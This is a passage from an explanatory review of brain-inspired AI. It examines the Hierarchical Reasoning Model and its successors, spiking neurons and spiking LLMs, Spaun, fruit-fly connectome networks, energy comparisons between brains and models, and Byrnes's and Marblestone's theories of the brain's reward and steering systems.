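Running the outer loop for two segments instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and running it for eight doubled the one-segment score. The loop also works with a plain transformer inside it, so this gain does not depend on the hierarchy. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 segments but run for only one at test time still beat a model trained with one by more than 15 points.

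It is hard to give neuroscience much credit for HRM's refinement loop and halting mechanism, because the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, already had both. A supporter of HRM could argue that the loop comes from the brain, since Wang and colleagues list feedback connections among their inspirations.

ARC Prize left out the other 560 training puzzles and trained HRM only on the example pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles, keeping the test answers hidden. HRM still scored 31%. Most of its original score therefore comes from fitting the weights to a few examples of each puzzle, with some help from the other puzzles in the same test. If the slow module were an abstract planner, practice on the 560 other puzzles should presumably have helped more.

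HRM can determine which rule to apply only from a puzzle's identifier, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier it has not seen in training. An engineer has to retrain it with the new puzzle's examples included, whereas a person can look at the examples and start. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that showing HRM the examples directly worked well on larger datasets, but that identifiers did much better on the small ARC set. The need for retraining has nothing to do with the hierarchy, but it makes HRM a poor candidate for human-like general intelligence however well it scores.

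ARC Prize also found that using 300 altered copies of each puzzle worked nearly as well as using 1,000, and that using 30 came within about 4 points.

### Removing the hierarchy

Ge and colleagues in Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, which studies both the brain and AI, got a similar result on Sudoku. They replaced HRM's two four-layer modules with one eight-layer module that updated at every step. The single module did as well or slightly better, and it finished in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

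They also questioned the claim that HRM's training is unusually brain-like. It closely resembles how diffusion models are trained, which are image generators that learn to turn a noisy picture into a clean one. Those models also learn each step separately, without retracing the whole sequence. And HRM still sends precise errors backwards through the layers of each module, and it is hard to explain how a brain could do this.

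Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, went further in October 2025 with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has a single two-layer network and two states, the current answer y and a scratchpad z. In each round, the network updates z six times, using the puzzle as input, then updates y once from z. Each segment has three rounds, and TRM backpropagates through the whole third round.

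| System | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| o3-mini | Undisclosed | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |

These are public test sets. Another version of TRM, which used ordinary layers instead of attention, reached 87.4% on Sudoku but failed every maze. TRM won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Large models were already well ahead on ARC-AGI, though. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists Grok 4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

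The ablations, all on Sudoku, are more informative than the headline scores:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the fast and slow steps | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% |

The one-step gradient hurt HRM's performance the most, although Wang and colleagues had defended it as closer to how the brain learns. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the justification for it fails because HRM runs only four steps before assuming that the state has settled, and Wang and colleagues' plots show the state still changing. Backpropagating through a full round takes more memory but produces a far better solver.

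The experiments show that one network can do both jobs, and that calling the two states an "answer" and "scratch paper" explains them as well as the comparison with the brain does. They do not show that two speeds are useless, because TRM keeps part of HRM's timing by updating z more often than y, and it needs both states. Poggio's group later found a way to drop the second state as well. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes a single-state model that matches TRM on Sudoku if each step also receives the state from which the segment started, but does much worse otherwise. The second state may therefore help mainly by stopping the network from losing track of the problem.

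TRM has the same problem with identifiers as HRM. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested the version verified by ARC Prize, which scored 40% on the public puzzles. When they gave it the same grids with a blank or random identifier, it scored 0%. Voting over 1,000 altered copies accounted for almost 11 of the 40 points. The first recursion step already reached about 94% of the final score, so on these puzzles TRM does little of the long, repeated reasoning its design allows.

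### Reasoning or guessing

Two studies in 2026 looked at what HRM does while it solves a puzzle. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, published in January, Ren and Liu found that HRM can solve extremely hard Sudokus yet fail one with a single blank square. On very easy puzzles it often found the right answer and then lost it as it kept computing, and it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. This contradicts the theory behind the one-step gradient, which assumes that a solved puzzle stays solved.

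HRM's error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from one segment to the next. But Ren and Liu found that on a single puzzle, the error usually stayed level for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once, or never dropped. HRM seemed to get stuck near wrong answers that broke only a few rules, and on some puzzles it never got out. They conclude that HRM guesses where to settle rather than working towards the answer step by step.

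If so, more guesses should help, and they did. Ren and Liu added easier puzzles to the training data, tried nine versions of each test puzzle with the digits relabelled, and took votes from ten saved copies of the network. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9% with the same architecture, a far bigger gain than anyone has got from the hierarchy.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, September 2026) compared HRM with four other networks on Sudoku. A flat transformer that repeated its layers did slightly better than HRM, while the two networks that did not refine their answers did much worse.

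They also interfered with each state to see what it did. On Sudoku, the slow state seems to hold the developing solution. Freezing it after the first segment cut the share of correct squares by about 9 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. On mazes, by contrast, swapping in the fast state from a different maze cut the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 points in all but the earliest segments, while swapping the slow state did little until the last segment. Training therefore determines what each module does, so the slow one is not always the planner or the fast one the worker.

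Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining a solution, but this may be compatible with guessing. Their evidence for steady refinement consists mostly of averages over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu found that sudden jumps in individual puzzles also produce a smooth average.

### HRM-Text

In May 2026 the same company, Sapient Intelligence, applied the design to language, where most tasks don't have one right answer as Sudoku does. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 1 billion weights, in two modules of 16 layers each. For each token, the model runs the fast module three times and the slow module once, then does the same again. It therefore computes 128 layers per token from 32 stored layers, which takes about four times as much computation as a plain transformer of its size.

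HRM-Text drops much of what made the original distinctive, including the halting signal. It begins training with gradients through the last two module runs and gradually extends them to the last five. It also needed a new way of normalising its activity, because repeating the same layers tends to make language model training unstable.

HRM-Text's training data is also unusual, consisting only of instruction-response pairs, with no general web text. The loss counts only the response, and the network can process the whole instruction in both directions before it generates a response. Training on 40 billion unique tokens took 46 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $1,472.

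HRM-Text scored 60.7% on MMLU (general knowledge), 84.5% on GSM8K (school word problems) and 56.2% on MATH (competition problems). Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-weight model from Meta, scored 58.0%, 77.7% and 48.0% on the same tests. Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights, scored 65.8%, 75.5% and 40.0%. Wang and colleagues estimate that training HRM-Text took between 96 and 432 times less computation than training the open models they compared it with.

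HRM-Text also scored 81.9% on ARC-Challenge (ARC-C), a multiple-choice test of school science questions. ARC here stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge, after the institute that made the test. It is unrelated to ARC-AGI, which is not among HRM-Text's eight benchmarks.

The comparison with open models makes HRM-Text look somewhat better than it is. Its training data includes FLAN, a collection of instructions made from the practice questions of many academic tests, including the ARC-Challenge. Models trained mostly on general text get far less of this practice. Wang and colleagues checked for leaked test questions and found a small effect on only one benchmark, but practising the format is a separate advantage. On MMLU, which has no large set of practice questions of its own, three of the open models beat HRM-Text. Sapient Intelligence also warns on the model's download page, *HRM-Text-1B*, that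 the model is not a chat assistant.

Its ablations are much better than those in the 2025 paper. The four models below have about 1 billion weights each and used the same amount of computation in training:

| Architecture | Training method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Predict all the text | 40.6% | 51.9% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Plain transformer | HRM-Text's method | 53.2% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
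| HRM | Predict all the text | 43.7% | 60.2% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| HRM | HRM-Text's method | 60.7% | 81.9% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

The training method, which has no particular connection with the brain, accounts for more of the gain than the architecture does on all four tests. The architecture adds another 7 to 10 points, more than ARC Prize found on puzzles.

It is less clear how much of that comes from the hierarchy. The closest test compares HRM with a transformer that repeats a single stack of layers, again with matched computation. HRM scored 82.2% on DROP, a reading test, and the looped transformer scored 76.2%. On MMLU, no competing model in the comparison scored above 56.7%. So HRM beats simple repetition, at least in this group's own experiments. However, HRM differs from the looped transformer in three ways (two networks, two states and two speeds), and the comparison can't separate their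 effects.

The team's test against TRM suggests that having two networks saves computation in language models. At 0.6 billion weights, a TRM with the same schedule did about as well as HRM or slightly better, but it took twice as much computation because it ran its whole network at every step. At 1 billion weights, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation equal, TRM became unstable in training. None of the experiments tested whether the two speeds matter, which would require keeping both networks and updating them equally often.

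In *LoopVL*, an outside group (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has since used HRM-Text's code and three-to-one schedule for a model that answers questions about images. It beat a plain transformer of the same size on all eight tests they compared, by 23 points on reading charts, but used 2.7 times as much training computation. Against two transformers about four times its size, which used slightly more computation, it won five of the eight tests and narrowly lost three. This is good evidence that repeating layers can replace a large number of weights, but it doesn't show that a hierarchy helps, because the transformers in that comparison ran each layer only once.

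## Copying neurons and their wiring

HRM copies a loose idea about the brain's timing, and its units are still ordinary weighted sums. Other groups copy the brain much more literally. Some build networks from units that fire spikes, and some run the wiring of a real insect's brain as a program. Most of these groups want to save energy, since the brain needs only about 20 watts, but a few also present this work as a route to general intelligence.

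### How a spiking neuron works

An ordinary artificial unit has no memory, so the same inputs always give the same output. A spiking unit has a voltage that rises and falls over time. The standard simple version is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V_rest is the level it settles at without input, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops to a reset value. *From Neuronal Models to Neuronal Dynamics and Image Processing* (2018), a tutorial, explains that the neuron is said to "integrate" because it sums its inputs and to "leak" because their effect decays exponentially.

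Suppose the resting and reset voltages are −70 millivolts (mV), the threshold is −55 mV, τ is 10 milliseconds, and a steady input makes R · I equal to 20 mV. In the first millisecond, the voltage rises by about 20/10 = 2 mV, to −68 mV. The leak then pulls it back slightly, so in the next millisecond it rises by only about 1.8 mV. The voltage reaches the threshold after about 14 milliseconds, and the neuron fires and resets, which gives about 72 spikes a second. Doubling the input raises the rate to about 213 spikes a second. If R · I is only 14 mV, the voltage levels off at −56 mV, just below the threshold, so the neuron never fires.

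The timing of incoming spikes also matters. If each spike adds 8 mV, two that arrive together raise the voltage to −54 mV and the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, most of the first one's 8 mV has leaked away before the second arrives, so the voltage reaches only about −59 mV and the neuron doesn't fire.

Spikes make networks harder to train. Backpropagation depends on calculating how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly, but a neuron either spikes or doesn't, so a slight change usually has no effect. Engineers therefore treat the jump between not spiking and spiking as a smooth slope when they calculate the weight changes, or they train an ordinary network and then convert it into a spiking one.

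### Richer neurons

The LIF neuron leaves out how a cell produces a spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked that out in 1952 from recordings of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

C · dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a leak. Each g is how easily ions pass through one type of channel when it is fully open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The values m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on the voltage. An input raises the voltage, which opens the m gates. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, so more gates open. Then the h gates close, the n gates open, potassium flows out and the voltage falls below its resting level. The model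 needs no separate rule for the threshold or the reset because these equations produce the whole spike.

This realism takes a lot of computation. The LIF model needs about 5 arithmetic operations to simulate a millisecond of a neuron's activity. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs about 1,200. *Brain-Inspired Spiking Neural Networks for Industrial Fault Diagnosis* (2024), a survey, gives this amount of computation as the reason engineers rarely build large networks from the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

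*Network model with internal complexity bridges artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2024), published in *Nature Computational Science*, argues that engineers can improve a network not only by adding units (external complexity) but also by making each unit more complex (internal complexity). It proves that a network of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons can match the behaviour and performance of a bigger network of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. One Hodgkin–Huxley neuron is equivalent to four LIF neurons that are wired in a particular way and have parameters that change over time. This fits the finding that an ordinary network needs several layers to imitate one biological neuron. Xinhua (2024), China's state news agency, described the approach as a way "to achieve general intelligence".

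The result doesn't support that description. If the two networks are equivalent, the larger LIF network can do whatever the Hodgkin–Huxley network can, so the complex neurons make the network smaller without adding a new ability. The experiments also used small networks on small benchmark problems, a much narrower range of tasks than even a weak LLM attempts. It is doubtful that the smaller network saves any computation, since one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron replaces four simple ones but, by Izhikevich's count, takes as much computation as 240. Engineers would have to simulate the complex neuron much more efficiently or build its behaviour directly into a chip.

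### Why spikes could save energy

An ordinary chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that, on a typical chip of the time, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) of energy and adding them took 0.9. Fetching a number from the main memory took hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it.

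Spikes reduce the arithmetic because each one is either present or absent, so the receiving neuron only has to add the weight. This takes 0.9 picojoules, instead of 4.6 for a multiplication and an addition. Neurons that don't fire require no arithmetic. But a spiking neuron may have to fire several times to convey what an ordinary unit sends as one number, and after about five spikes the saving is gone. The saving is even smaller compared with ordinary networks that use 8-bit numbers, since Horowitz put an 8-bit multiplication at only 0.2 picojoules.

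Placing memory close to processors reduces the larger use of energy, which comes from moving data. In a brain, the synapse both stores the connection's strength and applies it. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi imitate this by putting small memories next to the circuits that do the sums. Chips can also do this without using spikes. IBM's NorthPole chip, from 2023, keeps its memory beside its processors but runs ordinary networks. It classified about 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor (GPU) of the same manufacturing generation. However, the whole network has to fit in on-chip memory, and each chip has only a couple of hundred megabytes, so a large language model would need a great many chips.

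### Spiking language models

The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which took part in the work on internal complexity, also builds the best-known spiking LLMs, but these use simpler neurons. In 2025 it released two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports that they matched many open models with less than 2% of the usual training data. They needed so little because the team started from existing LLMs and trained them further.

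The 2026 version has 5 billion weights and was converted from Qwen3-4B, a small LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SpikingBrain2.0* that realistic spiking neurons are poorly suited to training at this scale, so their model uses spikes to encode numbers. An ordinary unit's output becomes an 8-bit whole number. One bit gives the sign, and each of the other seven becomes a time step, with a spike for a 1 and no spike for a 0. If the output is 20, which is 0010100 in binary, there are two spikes, worth 16 and 4. To multiply 20 by a weight of 3, the chip adds 48 and 12. Unlike in an LIF neuron, nothing leaks or builds up towards a threshold from one token to the next.

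About 64% of the time steps have no spike. In a simulated chip design, this cut power by almost half compared with ordinary 8-bit multiplication and lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. Pan and colleagues have not measured the saving on a real neuromorphic chip running the whole model. On GPUs they use ordinary 8-bit arithmetic without spikes. The model's most striking gain, producing the first token about ten times sooner on a 4-million-token input, comes from a form of attention that needs less computation.

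The conversion cost some ability. These are the scores after ordinary instruction tuning, except in the last row, which compares versions that reason at length before answering:

| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 89.2% | 81.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 72.3% | 52.3% |
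| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 76.7% | 33.3% |

Further training on a reasoning model's outputs raised the last score to 46.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to limited training data, and they may well be right. The scores show that a small LLM can keep most of its ability when engineers rewrite its arithmetic as spikes. But the model acquired nearly all of its ability as an ordinary transformer, so the scores can't show that spikes help a network to learn or generalise.

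### Spaun, an early whole brain

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo tried to copy the brain's overall organisation as well as its neurons. Their model, Spaun, appeared in *Science* in 2012. It had 2.5 million simulated LIF neurons, grouped to represent about 20 brain areas. It received images of digits and symbols through one small simulated eye and wrote its answers with a simulated arm.

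A symbol at the start of each trial set the task. Visual areas compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and areas modelled on the prefrontal cortex held these lists in working memory. A model of the basal ganglia compared the contents of memory with a set of possible actions and chose the best match, which the thalamus passed on. Motor areas then turned the answer into arm movements.

Spaun could do eight tasks without any changes to the model between them. It recognised digits, copied them in the same handwriting, memorised lists, counted, answered questions about a list, learned by trial and error which of three options gave the most reward, worked out simple rules for replacing symbols, and completed patterns like those in an IQ test. Like people, it remembered the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones.

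Spaun was a working system with the kind of coordination that Amiri Golilarz and colleagues asked for. But its designers decided what each area should compute and then solved for weights that would compute it. Only the trial-and-error task changed the weights as Spaun ran. It was human-like in some respects and could switch between tasks, but it could not learn a ninth task by itself. Simulating one second of its activity also took about two and a half hours. A 2018 version had more than 6 million neurons and could do a few more tasks, but this was a small improvement compared with the progress of deep networks in the six years between the versions.

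### What a wiring map contains

Eliasmith's group had to guess most of the connections, but a connectome records the real ones. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) explains that tracing means telling each thread apart from its neighbours in the same slice and in the slices just above and below. Deep networks do most of the tracing. Google's network starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object, and human experts correct its mistakes.

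In September 2026, after a decade of work, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier one, and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, researchers can trace a signal from the eye to the muscles. They can also compare it with the map of a female fly to see where the sexes differ. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons, and Januszewski and Jain consider mapping one out of reach for now.

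Fly connectomes show only chemical synapses, so they miss the direct electrical links between some cells and the effects of neuromodulators, according to the encyclopedia article *Drosophila connectome*. The biologist Gerald Rubin says in The Public's Radio's *From fruit fly to this guy* that scientists still have to learn how the wiring varies from fly to fly and what the cells that are not neurons do. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how quickly each neuron leaks charge, or how learning changes the connections. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still can't predict most of the worm's behaviour from it.

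Modellers usually fill these gaps by training. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the fixed wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, letting training set the unknown properties of the cells. The activity of its units then matched recordings of real fly neurons from 26 earlier studies. So the wiring, together with the right task, carries a good deal of information about how the circuit works.

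Training can also hide a mismatch between a brain's wiring and the body it controls. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a simulated fly. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly and trained the combination until it walked, as The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports. A walking simulation is therefore very weak evidence that the wiring inside it is the right one. The same caution applies to *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), because a large trainable network can learn many tasks whatever its wiring.

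### The fly that was "ten times" better

Supporters of connectome-based AI sometimes say that a network with a fly's wiring is ten times as efficient as a transformer. The claim probably comes from *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which used the wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues had mapped that brain's 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses in *The connectome of an insect brain*.

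Yu and colleagues fixed the connections between neurons at strengths estimated from synapse counts. They trained only the layers that feed information into the fly network and the layers that read its output. After training on 10,000 chess games, the system solved about 60% of a set of chess puzzles, which they describe as nearly ten times better than a transformer of any size. This result measures accuracy after training on little data, and they did not measure energy use.

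The result is also hard to attribute to the fly's wiring. A program first turns each chess position into a graph that Yu and colleagues designed by hand. Its links show every possible move and whether that move is legal, captures a piece or defends one. A trained network then processes the graph and passes its output to the fly network. The transformers get the position as a line of text and have to learn how the pieces move. Yu and colleagues did not run the chess test with the fly's connections shuffled, so the graph and the network that processes it may account for most of the performance. With 100 times as many training games, their system improved only to 63%, while the largest transformer on the same benchmark, trained on 10 million games, solves well over 90%.

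A partial control on images used a network of similar size with fixed random connections in the middle. It scored 52% on a standard set of small photographs and 97% on handwritten digits, compared with 58% and 98% for the fly's wiring. The fly's wiring seems somewhat better than random wiring on these images, though a modern convolutional network gets well over 90% on the photographs.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, shows how easily a result like this can come from the set-up. He trained networks to detect the direction of moving edges. One had the wiring of an adult fly's visual system, with 1.5 million connections, and another had random wiring. After five training steps, the fly network's error was 0.51, against 0.70 for the random network. But both had started from weights that earlier training had fitted to the fly's wiring. When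 both started from scratch, the difference in error vanished. The fly network still had slightly lower activity, which would matter for energy use, but this difference also vanished when Dhiman compared it with a network in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but some connections led to different neurons.

His experiment stops after ten training steps, so it can't show which network would do best in the end. The reshuffling changed at most about a third of the connections, so even his strictest control kept most of the fly's wiring. The experiment does show that an early advantage can come entirely from an unfair start.

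Two studies from late 2026 found real but narrower savings. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, a fly-based network handled distorted video about as well as a densely connected one while using a fraction of the connections and computation. But a sparse network without the fly's wiring was just as efficient, so the savings seem to come from having few connections rather than from the fly's particular wiring. The networks in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* reached about 93% accuracy on chest X-rays with as few as 1.3 million weights, compared with 11.2 million in ResNet18, a common convolutional network. But they needed more arithmetic than ResNet18 because they use the same weights repeatedly.

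### Flourish

The largest commercial bet on this approach is Flourish, a New York startup that studies real neurons and their connections to design more economical AI. Its co-founder Thomas Reardon created Internet Explorer at Microsoft, then earned a doctorate in neuroscience and sold Meta a company that reads nerve signals at the wrist. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported Flourish's fundraising talks in April. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) cites a June report in Wired that the company had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos. Another investor is Catalio, which Jacob Vogelstein listed as his affiliation on the fly paper he co-wrote with Yu.

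Flourish wants its system, Cortex AI, to learn continuously and run on 20 to 50 watts. Unlike Intel, it is not designing chips. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Reardon blames the energy gap on the structure of current models and wants new algorithms that run on existing hardware. Flourish has not shown a working system, and Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the brain has the single "core algorithm" the company is looking for.

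The power target also means little without knowing what the system would do. A laptop that draws 50 watts can already run a small LLM. Flourish's goal is impressive only if Cortex AI matches much larger models, and the company has not published a test that would show whether it does.

### Counting the energy

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses

20 W × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh)

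That is the energy needed to produce a 20-year-old, or at least the 20-year-old's brain. The whole body uses about five times as much.

The energy used to train AI depends heavily on the model. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287,000 kWh. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts. Training HRM-Text took 46 hours on 16 chips of the same kind.

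| | Energy | Compared with a brain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 20 years | 3,500 kWh | 1 |
| HRM-Text, 1 billion weights | about 500 kWh | one-seventh |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 1.3 million kWh | about 370 times |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | about 21.6 million kWh | about 6,200 times |

The HRM-Text and Llama figures assume that every chip ran at full power, and they leave out cooling and failed experiments. On this measure, the gap between a large model and a brain is "a factor of thousands", as The Next Web puts it. HRM-Text used less energy than a brain, but it knows far less than a large model and has none of a person's practical experience, so low energy use alone doesn't make a model a good learner.

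Whether to divide a model's training energy by its number of users depends on what the comparison is for. A brain serves one person, and nobody can copy what it has learned into another, whereas a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes. If 100 million people used the largest Llama 3.1 model, its training would come to about 0.2 kWh each, or 11 hours of one brain's energy. Dividing by users makes sense for measuring how much energy society uses. It is irrelevant to how efficiently a machine learns, because the training took 21.6 million kWh however many people use the model.

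Running the model also uses energy. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. The machine may therefore already use less energy than a person to write a short letter or a summary. Jobs that keep an agent reasoning for hours use far more energy than a typical request.

Energy efficiency is also a different property from generality. Machine Learning for Science (2024) estimates that a fruit fly's brain uses about 120 nanowatts for 130,000 neurons, or less than a picowatt (a trillionth of a watt) per neuron. A human neuron uses about 250 times as much. The fly's brain is more efficient per neuron, but only humans learn chess, law and cooking. A spiking version of an LLM that used a tenth of the power would still fail wherever the original failed.

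More energy-efficient chips could still help indirectly. If Sutton is right that methods which use more computation do best in the long run, a chip that does ten times as much computation per joule would help any method, including deep learning. It would matter most for a robot or phone that has to learn all day on a battery. But that is a reason to build better hardware, and so far neither spikes nor a fly's wiring has given a network an ability that ordinary networks lack.

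## Copying the brain's reward signals

Spiking chips and fly connectomes copy how the brain computes. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have more to learn from what the brain optimises than from how it computes. In a 2025 essay for Asterisk, he splits a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signals, meaning the losses and rewards that define success. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architecture and learning rules but neglected training signals.

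Marblestone builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, who named the steering subsystem. They agree on roughly how the brain's rewards work, but Marblestone's hunch is that evolved training signals are a large part of why people learn so well. Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mainly from the learning algorithm of the cortex, and that rewards mostly determine what people use it for. If Byrnes is right, copying the rewards would give a machine more human-like motives without making it much more general.

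### Two subsystems

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless at birth and gradually improve with experience. The regions that learn this way form the learning subsystem, which takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum, striatum (which helps to select actions) and amygdala (which is important in learning what to fear). Genes still determine its layout and learning rules, much as engineers choose a neural network's architecture before training it.

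The steering subsystem is everything else, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It consists largely of specific inborn rules. For example, when an animal is short of food, the hypothalamus produces hunger, slows growth and starts sending reward signals to the cortex when the animal finds food. Some rules act directly on the body, and others send reward and error signals to the learning subsystem.

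On this account, people and squirrels have similar learning algorithms but develop very different skills because their rewards differ. A squirrel might get a reward for burying nuts and a person for winning respect. These rewards come from inborn drives. Drives and experience together can produce goals that nobody is born with, such as getting out of debt.

The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent a hawk. Mice therefore have a separate brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes them run away. The circuit is crude, but a mouse that had to learn this response by trial and error would probably be killed before it did.

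Byrnes thinks general intelligence needs only a few drives. One is curiosity, and another may be an attraction to human faces and voices, without which a curious learner might study the shapes of clouds instead of people. Even these may matter only early on, since a capable agent can learn that exploring is useful. He doesn't think intelligence requires the drives behind kindness and guilt, because some sociopaths lack the usual social instincts but are still intelligent. An engineer could also give a brain-like learner a drive that no animal has, such as raising a company's bank balance.

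### How a fear could attach to an idea

A hardwired detector can explain why someone flinches at a spider running across the floor. It can't explain why the same person shudders when a friend says there is one on their back, because the brainstem has no concept of a spider and can't interpret English. Byrnes's explanation, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is that small learning circuits predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. He calls them short-term predictors or Thought Assessors, and thinks that most are in the striatum and amygdala. With a spider, the process would go roughly like this:

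1. A woman is daydreaming about a concert when a spider runs past. Her superior colliculus, a small visual area in the brainstem, detects a dark, fast-moving shape, and her heart races.
2. The brainstem also turns her eyes towards the shape and forces her attention onto what she sees. The cortex stops representing the concert and represents the spider instead.
3. A predictor in her amygdala receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the racing heart. In simplified form, the weight on each signal changes by

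   Δwᵢ = η · (r − p) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of concept i, p is the prediction, and r is 1 if her heart raced and 0 if it didn't. The learning rate η is above zero only while she is attending to what she sees. A month later, a friend tells her there is a spider on her back. She can't see it, but the word activates the same concept, so the predictor responds. The brainstem acts on the prediction, and her heart races again.

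If η is 0.5 and every weight starts at zero, the weight on "spider" rises to 0.5 after one encounter, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The weight on "concert" stays at zero, because she had stopped thinking about the concert by the time the predictor learned. Genes only have to connect a predictor to a reaction. Learning finds the concepts that go with that reaction, so genes don't have to specify which neurons mean "spider".

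Attention may not be selective enough for this. The woman also saw the floor and perhaps a friend standing nearby, and she should not learn to fear either. Byrnes replies that attention moves about ten times a second, so most of the learning happens while she is thinking about the spider. The learning rate also can't be exactly zero during imagination, since therapists can reduce some fears by having patients imagine what frightens them.

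### From reactions to social motives

Social motives are harder to explain, because they often depend on what somebody else feels. Byrnes thinks the brain detects other people's feelings with predictors it trained on the person's own feelings.

Suppose one of Ana's predictors has learned to link the idea of feeling stressed with real stress in her body. It learned this only while she was attending to her own body. She then turns to her colleague Ben, who looks stressed. Inborn detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal in her steering subsystem that means, roughly, "this is about another person". That signal also cuts off her attention to her own body for a fraction of a second, so the feeling her cortex represents at that moment is the one she associates with Ben. The predictor's output indicates stress, and because the signal is on, her steering subsystem can treat the stress as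 Ben's.

Her steering subsystem could then turn Ben's feelings into a reward for Ana, roughly as follows:

reward = (friend or enemy) × (importance to Ana) × (how pleased Ben seems)

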